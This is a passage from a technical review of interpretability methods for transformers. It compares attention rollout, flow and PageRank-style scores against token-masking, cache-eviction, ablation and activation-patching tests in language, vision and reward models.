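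The original evidence for rollout and flow comes from Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, which chooses between singular and plural verbs with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". On 2,000 test sentences, the average rank correlation with blank-out was 0.71 for rollout through all six layers, 0.70 for flow, and 0.29 for the CLS token's raw attention weights in the last layer.

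Last-layer attention was a weak baseline because positions there already mix many tokens. In the first layer, the raw attention weights of CLS had a correlation of 0.69 with the blank-out scores. Tracing paths through six layers therefore gained almost nothing over reading one row of the first attention matrix. When gradients replaced blank-out as the standard, rollout again gained almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.53 for first-layer attention. Flow did somewhat better, at 0.61.

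First-layer rollout had a correlation with blank-out of only 0.32, compared with 0.69 for first-layer raw attention. The two differ only by the identity matrix added in rollout, which raises the weight of CLS on itself and leaves the other tokens in the same order. The drop must therefore come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. In short sentences, the treatment of one special token can change the correlation almost as much as the choice between rollout and last-layer attention.

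The correlations were much lower for a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 100 short film reviews. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Later tests on BERT by You and colleagues also gave correlations close to zero for rollout. The task may partly explain the difference. One noun usually determines whether a verb is singular, while whether a film review is positive can depend on many words, some of which conflict.

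### PageRank and gradients in text classifiers

Azarkhalili and colleagues compared their PageRank scores with thirteen other methods on 12-layer BERT classifiers, replacing the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token. The datasets were short (SST2) and long (IMDB) film reviews, reviews of businesses (Yelp) and products (Amazon), and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). The table gives AOPC for six of the methods.

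| Score | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
| PR-A (attention, PageRank) | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| AttGrads (attention, gradients) | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.348 | 0.379 |
| AttCAT (attention, gradients, token vectors) | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
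| PR-AG (attention, gradients, PageRank) | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 | 0.415 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB. It also did worse in all four tests with DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST2 and Yelp. This is the reverse of the 2020 result for last-layer attention. Rollout's rows grow more alike with depth, and its equal split gives the residual connection much less weight than it has in BERT. Either could explain the poor results, but these tests can't separate the two.

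PR-A beat raw attention on all five datasets, by 0.011 to 0.080. The advantage was less consistent in other models. With DistilBERT on SST2, for example, both methods scored 0.355.

Four rows of the table separate the effect of PageRank from that of gradients. AttGrads multiplies attention weights by their gradients and drops negative values, much as PR-AG does, but without a random walk. Averaged over the datasets, adding either PageRank or gradients raises AOPC by 0.036, whether or not the score already uses the other.

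AttCAT suggests that a method can get most of PageRank's gain without a graph. It combines attention weights with the tokens' internal vectors and their gradients, but it doesn't run a walk. On average, it came within 0.011 of PR-AG. The contents of the tokens' vectors, which the attention graph leaves out, seem to provide much of the same gain.

The gain from PR-A may not come from the walk. If the code follows the written definition, PR-A without damping would rank tokens by the attention they receive in the first layer. Azarkhalili and colleagues didn't include the obvious control, a ranking by first-layer column sums. First-layer attention did very well in the 2020 test, so I expect column sums to account for a good part of the gain.

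The comparison also lacks a random ranking. Masking 90% of a review will usually damage the prediction whatever the order, so we don't know how much of raw attention's 0.343 a random order would achieve. The comparison also omits attention flow, including the Azarkhalili and Libbrecht version, so we can't tell from the table whether flow or PageRank uses the graph better.

Azarkhalili and colleagues also recorded the classifiers' F1 scores after masking, and the result for PR-A was different. A lower F1 score means that masking did more harm, and by this measure PR-A did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets. However, the published results for raw attention and for a method based only on gradients are identical in 19 of 20 places, so one row may be a copying error.

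The best evidence for PageRank comes from longer texts. Azarkhalili and colleagues grouped 2,000 IMDB reviews by length and used ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. PR-AG's lead over AttCAT was 0.011 for the shortest group and 0.031 when they included reviews of every length. They attribute this to the walk's ability to follow long-range connections. That is possible, but the test didn't include AttGrads, the closest method without a walk.

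### Masking parts of images

Erel and colleagues compared TokenRank, a random-walk method, with column sums on 5,000 photographs. They used several families of image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
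| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention of CLS | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Attention of centre patch | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Column sums | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank came first in every family, but its lead over column sums was small, at 0.01 for ViT, the standard vision transformer, and 0.07 for DINOv2, where it was largest. Random masking did far less damage than masking by any attention-based ranking.

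The centre-patch ranking uses only the attention weights of the patch in the middle of the image, yet it came within 0.01 of TokenRank for both CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv1, which learned from pictures without labels. In early layers, the centre patch attends mainly to its neighbours, so the test removes patches roughly from the middle outwards. Photographers usually put the subject near the middle, so a ranking can do well on photographs without much information about the particular image, just as a ranking of words can do well by getting the positions right.

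The large gap between attention-based and random rankings also partly results from the test's design. Erel and colleagues blocked attention to the chosen patches in the first half of the layers, rather than covering up parts of the picture. Most random patches have small attention weights, so blocking them has little effect on a head's output. The test measures reliance on attention to a patch in the early layers but can't measure the patch's total effect, because the residual connection still carries the patch's vector to later layers, which can use it.

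Erel and colleagues excluded CLS from masking because masking it made accuracy collapse. They also left the later layers unmasked because masking them lowered accuracy too steeply to compare methods. In another version of the test, they distributed the masking unevenly among the heads. Even a random distribution lowered accuracy more than an equal one, probably because near-complete masking in some heads does more damage than light masking in every head. The drop in accuracy thus depends on how the experimenter spreads the masks as well as on the ranking.

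Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to recognise nine defect patterns in maps of silicon wafers, which show the working and defective chips. They then set pixels in the input to zero in the order given by rollout. The area under the probability curve was 0.22, against 0.48 for a random order. Averaged over three training runs, it was 0.21 for rollout and 0.37 for the last layer's attention. Multiplying the layers together helped a lot here, unlike in most of the BERT tests.

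Rollout still did worse than RISE, which doesn't use the model's internals and had an AUC of 0.09. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives a pixel a high score if the model tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. We should expect a score built from interventions to predict the effects of another intervention well, but the gap shows how much rollout could improve, even on a test that favours it.

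Some predictions don't depend on a small set of pixels. Rollout's AUC was 0.07 for wafers with a defect in the centre and 0.59 for wafers without a defect pattern. Hiding part of a clean wafer doesn't create a defect, so the model can go on predicting that there is none. A high AUC for such images is therefore weak evidence against the ranking.

### Why segmentation and probing don't measure reliance

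Many image studies support a score by showing that its map covers the object in the picture. Erel and colleagues did this on 4,276 photographs, using attention from FLUX, an image-generation model. They compared the maps with outlines of the objects using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Taking a walk of two steps instead of one raised the average IoU from 64.0% to 70.2%.

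This result doesn't show that FLUX, or any classifier, relies on the highlighted patches. A classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it. A map that covers the boat exactly would then get a perfect segmentation score, even though hiding the boat would hardly change the prediction. The result isn't evidence for the long-run ranking either. With a third step the overlap fell to 63.3%, and Erel and colleagues explain that their version of the walk eventually settles on background regions.

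Jia and colleagues found a clear case in which the map that located faults better was worse at showing which pixels the model needed. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect faults in photographs of manufactured objects, for which outlines of the faults were available. Rollout's average IoU with the real faults was 0.24, about twice RISE's 0.12. But when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, the AUC was 0.77 for rollout and 0.66 for RISE, and a lower AUC is better on this test.

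Probing has a similar limitation. Erel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in a picture from attention maps alone. With maps from DINOv1, it was right 77.5% of the time using TokenRank and 75.5% using column sums, so the TokenRank maps contain slightly more usable information about the object. But the experiment trained a new classifier to use that information, and didn't change the original model or its input.

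The same applies to a test in which Azarkhalili and colleagues surrounded film reviews with neutral sentences. They measured focus on the original text as the share of a method's top tenth of tokens that stayed the same or within the review. With the longest additions, this share was 71% for PR-AG and 61% for raw attention. It is sensible for a score to stay on the review, but finding out whether the classifier also ignored the added sentences requires removing or changing them.

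### Which tokens are enough

Hiding the top-ranked tokens tests whether they are necessary, and keeping only those tokens tests whether they are sufficient. Azarkhalili and colleagues ran the second test by masking tokens from the bottom of the ranking, so here a smaller fall in probability is better. Averaged over the five datasets, the probability fell by 0.16 for rollout, 0.14 for raw attention, 0.11 for PR-A, 0.09 for AttCAT and 0.08 for PR-AG. On long film reviews, it fell by only 0.012 for PR-AG, so a small share of the words was usually enough to preserve the prediction. PR-A did better than raw attention on three datasets, equally well on Amazon and slightly worse on SST2.

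For images, the corresponding test starts from a blank picture and adds pixels in order of rank. A large area under the probability curve means that the top pixels soon restore the prediction. In Jia and colleagues' wafer test, the area was 0.69 for rollout and 0.82 for RISE. For the photographs of manufactured objects, it was 0.86 for rollout and 0.79 for RISE, although RISE had done better in the deletion test on the same model. On the photographs, then, rollout was better at finding pixels that are enough to restore the prediction, but worse at finding pixels that the model needs. A paper that reported only one of the two tests could favor either method, depending on which test it used.

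Cache eviction, a way to save memory in language models, also serves as a sufficiency test. As a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache. Long texts fill the memory, so eviction methods delete the vectors of tokens that seem unimportant. If the model still does its task well, the remaining vectors were enough.

Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, choose which tokens to keep with a version of PageRank whose random jumps favour recent tokens. They multiply each token's PageRank score by the length of its value vector, and they always keep the first four tokens because these act as sinks. One version of the method runs the walk on the attention between the most recent tokens and a sample of earlier ones. The other uses a co-attention graph, which connects all cached tokens and links two tokens strongly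 if the same recent positions attend to both.

The table shows average scores for the language model Qwen3-8B on sixteen long-text tasks. The model scored 47.3 with the full cache. SnapKV, an older method, ranks tokens by the attention they receive directly from recent positions.

| Ranking | 10% evicted | 50% evicted | 90% evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attention (SnapKV) | 47.1 | 45.1 | 35.1 |
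| PageRank, recent tokens and sample | 46.1 | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| PageRank, co-attention graph | 47.1 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| Value length alone | 48.7 | 48.5 | 35.2 |
| First PageRank × value length | 47.7 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| Co-attention PageRank × value length | 47.5 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

The first version of PageRank did worse than direct attention at every level. Its graph contains only the last 64 tokens and about one in 64 of the others, so most of the text gets no PageRank score of its own, and the result isn't a fair test of the idea. On the co-attention graph, which covers every cached token, PageRank did about as well as direct attention, so the extra steps of the walk made little difference.

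Value length made much more difference. With half the cache gone, ranking tokens by value length alone scored 48.5, and adding PageRank raised the score by at most 0.4. Value length doesn't use attention weights, so the result fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that a large weight on a short vector contributes little. PageRank became useful with 90% of the cache gone, when the co-attention version added 3.9 points to the score for value length alone. On RULER, another set of tasks, a method that predicts future attention without a walk did as well as Kim and Park's with half the cache gone, scoring 86.7 against their 86.5 and 86.6.

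Kim and Park also report a result more favourable to the walk. Using attention in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they compared PageRank with the direct attention of a single position, and with random, recency and frequency rankings. Evicting tokens by PageRank changed the model's output distribution the least. A walk may help when a method starts from a single position's attention, and may add less when the method can already average over many recent positions.

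Evicting a token's vectors is different from deleting the word from the input. In these tests on long texts, Kim and Park evicted vectors after the model had read the whole input, so later tokens had already attended to the evicted ones and could have copied their content. Suppose a name appears once, at the start of a document, and the vectors of a later sentence now carry it. Evicting the name's own vectors may do no harm, although deleting the name from the document would make a question about it unanswerable. Eviction results therefore show what the model still needs to read, but they are weak evidence of which words originally shaped its answer.

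### Are masked inputs a fair test?

A classifier trained on ordinary reviews was trained on few, if any, in which half the words are mask tokens. The probability it gives the predicted class may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing words mattered. In Azarkhalili and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews, this probability was usually lowest when about 70% of the tokens were masked, and it rose slightly as more were masked. The last words masked may have been evidence against the predicted class. But the rise may also reflect how the classifier treats a text made up almost entirely of masks, and AOPC gives such texts the same weight as lightly masked ones.

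The choice of replacement can change how explanation methods rank. When Jia and colleagues blurred the top-ranked pixels of a wafer instead of setting them to zero, rollout's AUC rose from 0.22 to 0.69. Among four pairs of models and explanation methods, rollout on the vision transformer fell from first place to third, and a convolutional network that had been third came first. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring leaves part of a compact defect visible, whereas zero stands for the background and removes the defect entirely. But zeros can also distort the test, because in the middle of a wafer they can produce patterns that no real wafer has.

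A random ranking with the same number of masks controls for some of this, since both inputs are about equally incomplete. The control isn't perfect, because masking all the nouns may make a text stranger than masking the same number of scattered words. The random ranking also needs to use the same replacement, because blurring removes less evidence than zeros, whatever the order. Rollout's 0.69 would therefore be bad only if random blurring gave a similar or lower figure.

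In a retraining test, an experimenter masks the top-ranked tokens in every text, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is used to masks, a fall in accuracy reflects missing information. However, the new model can learn to use words that the original ignored. If the original relied on "dull" and ignored "slow", hiding "dull" would greatly reduce its accuracy, while a retrained model could use "slow" and do just as well. The positions of the masks can also reveal the correct label if the ranking tends to hide different parts of positive and negative reviews. Retraining is therefore a poor test of what the original model relies on, although it is a good test of what information the tokens add to the dataset.

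A milder option is to include randomly masked texts in the model's training from the start. The experimenter can then test every ranking on the same model without retraining it. The results apply to that model, which may rely on a wider range of words than one trained on complete texts.

The other approach replaces a word with one that keeps the text natural. A second language model can suggest replacements from the context, but the context often makes the original word easy to guess. In "a boring, tedious and ___ film", most suggestions will be negative, so the replacement hardly changes the predicted sentiment and the original word appears unimportant. The experiment then measures what the word adds to its context. Something similar happened with the blurred wafers, where the surrounding pixels could partly restore the defect.

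Swapping a word for one that differs in a chosen respect avoids that problem. Abnar and Zuidema did this for two sentences. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a name, the model correctly predicted a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" reversed the prediction. Rollout and flow had given high scores to both "article" and "systems". In "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun, the model got the verb wrong. Both methods gave a high score to NNS, which isn't the subject of the missing verb. Making NNS singular reversed the prediction, which showed that the scores had identified the word behind the mistake. Two sentences are too few to judge a ranking, and Abnar and Zuidema didn't report swapping "systems", so we can't tell whether its high score was also right.

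## Interventions inside the model

Deleting a word from the input changes everything the model later computes from it, so token-removal tests can't show which heads or positions carried the word's influence. To find out, researchers change activations inside the model while it runs. These interventions also match the attention graph more closely, because an experimenter can change one node or edge at a time.

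### Ablating a head

The simplest way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* and got noisy results. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the output removes that constant along with whatever the head computed from the text.

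Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts, which keeps the constant part of the output. The choice of texts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people and repeat one of the names. They took their averages from sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated.

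Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on one other text. This replacement is an output the model produces on some input, unlike a zero or an average, but it can bring in misleading information from the other text.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a component for which the constant seems to be what matters. The paper splits a model's attention and feed-forward blocks into small subcomponents and examines how the model predicts the token ">". Ablating all but one of the relevant attention output subcomponents in one layer lowered the token's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, but ablating the remaining one essentially destroyed performance. That subcomponent has strong links to many later components, so a centrality score would probably rank it high too. But its likely role is to keep activations at their usual size, which explains little about why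 the model predicted ">". As with the BOS token, a centrality score and an ablation can both indicate that a component is important even though it does nothing specific to the text.

### Activation patching

Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in a controlled way. The clean input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted input might have "Mary" in place of the second "John", which changes the expected answer from "Mary" to "John". The experimenter runs the model on both and stores the clean activations. A third run uses the corrupted input again but overwrites one activation with its clean value. The usual measure of the effect is

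$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ measures the output, for example as the gap between the logits of the two names. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1 means that it fully restored the clean output.

In the averaging model from the three-token example, the clean output is 0.78, and setting token 2 to zero gives a corrupted output of 0.18. After the first layer, positions 2 and 3 both hold some of token 2's number. Restoring the clean value at position 2 raises the output to 0.42, recovering 40% of the drop. Restoring position 3 instead raises it to 0.54, recovering 60%. Token 2's rollout score of 0.30 divides in the same proportions, with 0.12 from the path through position 2 and 0.18 from the path through position 3. In this simple model, rollout correctly predicts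 both token 2's total effect and how much of it passes through each position. Patching can test whether that still holds in a real transformer.

Patching can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the answer depends on the activations being replaced, whereas copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer.

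The corrupted input determines what patching can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used two corruptions for multiple-choice questions, one that swaps the correct option's letter and one that swaps its content. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could identify the winning option right after the models had read the last option, but could identify its letter only close to the point where the models answer. A corruption that changes only the letter would therefore miss much of the earlier decision.

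### Path patching and attention knockout

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only the connection between a sender head and a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a version with different names, and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original text again, with the sender's output taken from the other version and every other head held at its original output. Recalculate the feed-forward blocks, and record the input that the receiver would get.
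3. Run the original text once more, replace only that input to the receiver, and let everything after it run normally.

The change in the final output is the sender's effect through that receiver. The receiver can be the prediction or the query, key or value input of a later head. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also treats these three inputs as separate edges. An attention graph has no edges for effects on a later head's queries or keys. It contains the resulting attention weights but not the components that produced them.

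Attention knockout deletes an edge from the attention graph. The experimenter sets the match score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) points out that a knockout at one layer blocks only the direct route at that depth, so it doesn't measure all the information that flows from a token. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks windows of neighbouring layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual connections.

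In the averaging model, setting token 2 to zero lowers the output by 0.60. Blocking position 3 from reading position 2 lowers the output by 0.32 if done only in the first layer, 0.18 if done only in the second, and 0.53 if done in both. Even blocking both layers has a smaller effect than setting the token to zero, because softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the remaining tokens.

| Intervention | What changes | Question |
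|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A head's output becomes zero | Does the model need this head's output at all? |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes an average | Does it need the part that varies between texts? |
| Resampling | The output comes from another text | Does it need this text's output in particular? |
| Activation patching | An activation comes from a matched run | Where is the difference between the two inputs? |
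| Path patching | One component's input changes | Which later component uses that difference? |
| Attention knockout | One position can't read another | Does the model need this direct connection? |

### What path patching found in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task, which is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and other recent work still use the task as a test bed.

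They traced backwards from the prediction and found three heads in the last few layers that directly raise the gap. These heads, called name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Attention is a good guide for these heads, since the weight on a name correlated above 0.81 with how strongly the head pushed the prediction toward that name.

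Two other heads also attend to the names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident. Attention maps look similar for both kinds of head, so averaging attention over heads hides their opposite effects.

Path patching to the name movers' queries revealed another four heads, in the middle layers. From the last position, they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. An attention score would correctly rate that word as important, since the model uses it to identify the repeated name. But the attention map doesn't show that attending to this word makes the model less likely to predict "John". The four heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary".

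Wang and colleagues then patched in the outputs these four heads produced on sentences with altered names. When the two names swapped roles, the gap went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John". When the names were unrelated but in the same positions, the gap fell only to 2.45. When the repeated name was the same but first appeared in a different position, the gap fell to −0.99. The heads therefore mostly transmit where the repeated name first appeared and only partly which name it was, and an attention weight on the second "John" doesn't show either.

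Some ablation methods would hide this route too. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) ablates heads while holding all attention weights at their values from a normal run. Its results were similar without this restriction. But in the indirect-object task, the restriction would block the main effect of these four heads, which is to change where later heads attend.

Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues selected eight of them as backup name movers. One of the heads that had lowered the correct answer's score began to raise it. Someone who ran only this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they have the largest direct effect in the intact model.

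The final circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the gap when Wang and colleagues mean-ablate everything else. The circuit suggests that the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, so they correctly predicted that repeating both names would confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the share of sentences in which the model wrongly preferred "John" to 23%, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". But the circuit is incomplete. A search found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit and the whole model with gaps that differed by up to 3.09.

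*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) recovers part of the circuit without patching. It follows heads that put a weight of at least 0.5 on the relevant token and examines the signals that pass between them. The core of its trace had 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads it could have found. So large attention weights can help locate the circuit when a method also examines the signals between heads.

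### Attention received by steps of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with two interventions. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 10 difficult maths problems. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

Their attention score is the average attention that a sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. This is a form of weighted degree, calculated on sentences instead of tokens. They used what they call receiver heads, the heads whose attention is most concentrated on a few sentences.

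In the first intervention, resampling, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. In one solution, the model wrongly concluded that the base-16 number 66666 has 20 binary digits, and then wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666 in decimal". Continuations that kept this sentence were much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19, than those that replaced it. For the comparison with attention, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much a sentence changed the probability of later sentences, not of the final answer.

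The second intervention, attention suppression, is a knockout in every layer and head. It stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measures how much the predictions for later sentences change.

The attention score's average rank correlation was low, at 0.22 with the resampling effects and 0.19 with the suppression effects, although the correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. The two interventions also correlated weakly with each other, averaging 0.20 across pairs of sentences and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. These figures aren't directly comparable with the attention correlations, which use one total per sentence, but they suggest that attention's low correlations are partly due to the interventions. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, and suppression puts the model in a state it didn't encounter in training.

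Part of the correlation could also come from position. A later sentence shares attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues ignored sentences fewer than four places apart but did not otherwise correct for position.

They also ablated the receiver heads. Without ablation, the model answered 64.1% of a set of problems correctly. Ablating 256 of its 1,920 heads lowered this to 48.8% when they were receiver heads and 52.7% when they were other heads in the same layers. With 512 heads ablated, the figures were 27.7% and 37.3%. A head's attention pattern therefore helped to predict its importance, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only when they ablated 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's total.

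### Attention is better at coarse questions

In other comparisons, attention often identifies the right layer or kind of input but not the right head or token. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model that chooses between options written as a name followed by a description. When the names were moved onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. The model reads each decision from a marker token in front of the option. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered the rate to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 90%.

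Attention from markers to names roughly indicated which layers mattered: across layers, its rank correlation with the effects of the interventions was 0.73. Across heads the correlation was 0.01, so choosing heads by their attention would have been no better than choosing at random. However, the individual heads had small effects, at most 8.8 percentage points, and small effects are hard to rank.

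*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also found that the layer with more concentrated attention had the larger patching effect. In 31 two-layer models, the first layer's attention was concentrated on a few tokens, and patching that layer's output recovered a large part of the difference between two inputs. Patching the second layer recovered almost nothing. In 14 other models, the second layer had the concentrated attention and the larger effect.

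*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) tested individual input positions. Konda trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, from a list of 128 numbers. In the first layer, 198 of 200 heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest, which makes sense because the prime-numbered entries determine many of the others. But in the model Konda examined most closely, position 11 had an attention weight of 0.101 in one head and wasn't among the ten positions with the largest patching effects. Position 31 had the largest effect but an attention weight below 0.01, and three of the top ten positions weren't prime. The effects were small, with a maximum recovery of 3.4%, so the model seems to combine evidence from many positions.

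*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model that learns how much each block should read from the outputs of earlier layers. The feed-forward blocks gave an average weight of 0.60 to the current block and less than half as much to the original token vectors. Removing the current block's output from their input lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25, while removing the token vectors lowered it by 6.38.

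A score that uses more than attention weights can match the effects of knockouts more closely. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores components by how strongly they interact with later attention and feed-forward blocks, and compares the scores with the rise in perplexity after a knockout. In five language models, the average rank correlations within layers were 0.72 to 0.86 for the attention score and 0.86 to 0.96 for the feed-forward score. These scores measure links between the model's components, not attention between tokens, so they aren't evidence for rollout or PageRank on an attention graph.

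Very few studies compare rollout itself with patching effects. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollout agreed with patching less well than HETA did. HETA starts from a version of rollout that uses the value vectors, then adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. Like RISE, it has the advantage of already including an intervention.

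Pramanik and colleagues also gave four language models an irrelevant story followed by a passage containing the answer to a question. Rollout gave more weight to the story in all four. The story always came first, so rollout's bias toward early tokens could explain this. Their figures may be unreliable, because they define the score so that it can't exceed 1 but report values above 4 for their own method.

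No published study seems to have correlated attention flow, TokenRank or PageRank on the attention graph with patching effects. The evidence for those scores therefore comes mainly from token-removal tests.

### Contribution and patching in reward models

A score that includes the value vectors and feed-forward blocks can also disagree with interventions. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to write better ones. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the entries of its final vector, which is the sum of what all the blocks have added. Nadaf could therefore split the score among 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward blocks. To measure each block's effect, Nadaf patched its output from a worse response into the run on a better one.

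The average rank correlation between contributions and patching effects was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Each average covers only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, so the exact values mean little. But neither model showed the strong positive correlation one might expect. For the helpfulness pair in the first model, the last feed-forward block made the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, but had almost no patching effect. The first feed-forward block had the largest patching effect, at 30.3 points.

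Nadaf's explanation is that other components can compensate for a late block but not for an early one. That can't explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because only normalisation and the final scoring come after it. More likely, the block adds about the same amount to both responses, so exchanging its outputs changes little. Patching measures only what differs between the two responses, so it can miss a large contribution that is the same for every input.

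The first block's effect was almost five times the average difference in score between better and worse responses on helpfulness pairs. Nadaf patched all positions at once, and the two responses have different words in the same positions. Patching an early block therefore mixes two texts, which may account for part of the effect. Early blocks also act mainly through later ones, so their direct contributions should be smaller than their total effects. Path patching could separate the direct and indirect effects.

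### Redundancy and self-repair

The interventions can also give misleading results when a model has redundant parts, like the two "dull"s in "dull plot, dull acting". Suppose an output is $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

The table compares this function with two others. All three have an output of 1 when both inputs are 1.

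| Output | Fall after removing one input | Fall after removing both | Rise after restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the maximum, either input is sufficient and neither is necessary, whereas the minimum requires both. A graph that connects both inputs to the output with equal weights would give each a score of one half in all three cases. For the maximum, those scores reasonably describe the inputs' shared role, but they would count as errors in an ablation test. A low correlation between centrality and the effects of single ablations is therefore weaker evidence against centrality when a model has many redundant parts.

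The backup name movers are a more complicated case because they change their behaviour once the name movers are gone, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, but they didn't test this. A model that reasons at length can also recover by correcting a mistake several sentences later. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this is one reason they had to ablate so many heads to do much damage.

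A strong connection can also hide a weaker one. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with random or misplaced names, and it followed a misplaced name only 11% of the time. Blocking attention to the names lowered this to 5%, so the model hardly seemed to use them. But when they blocked attention to the descriptions, the rate rose to 56–58%. The connection to the names still worked, but the descriptions usually outweighed it.

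Testing groups of components can reveal these cases, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets. A group's effect also isn't always the sum of its parts' effects. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a graph to find communities of closely connected heads. In four models, it separately ablated five important heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. The effects of the first two ablations added up to well over the effect of the third, as they would if the output were the minimum of two inputs. A centrality score that gives each head one fixed number can't reproduce both patterns.

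### Measures and controls

An ablation result depends on the output measure as well as the replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy near its maximum can hide a loss of confidence that doesn't change the predicted token. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a similar problem with patching. Patching one layer's attention output made the model choose the other input's answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, while patching the complete vectors at that layer did so in 29. But the attention patch did shift the gap between the two answers' scores in the expected direction, about a seventh as far as patching the complete vectors did.

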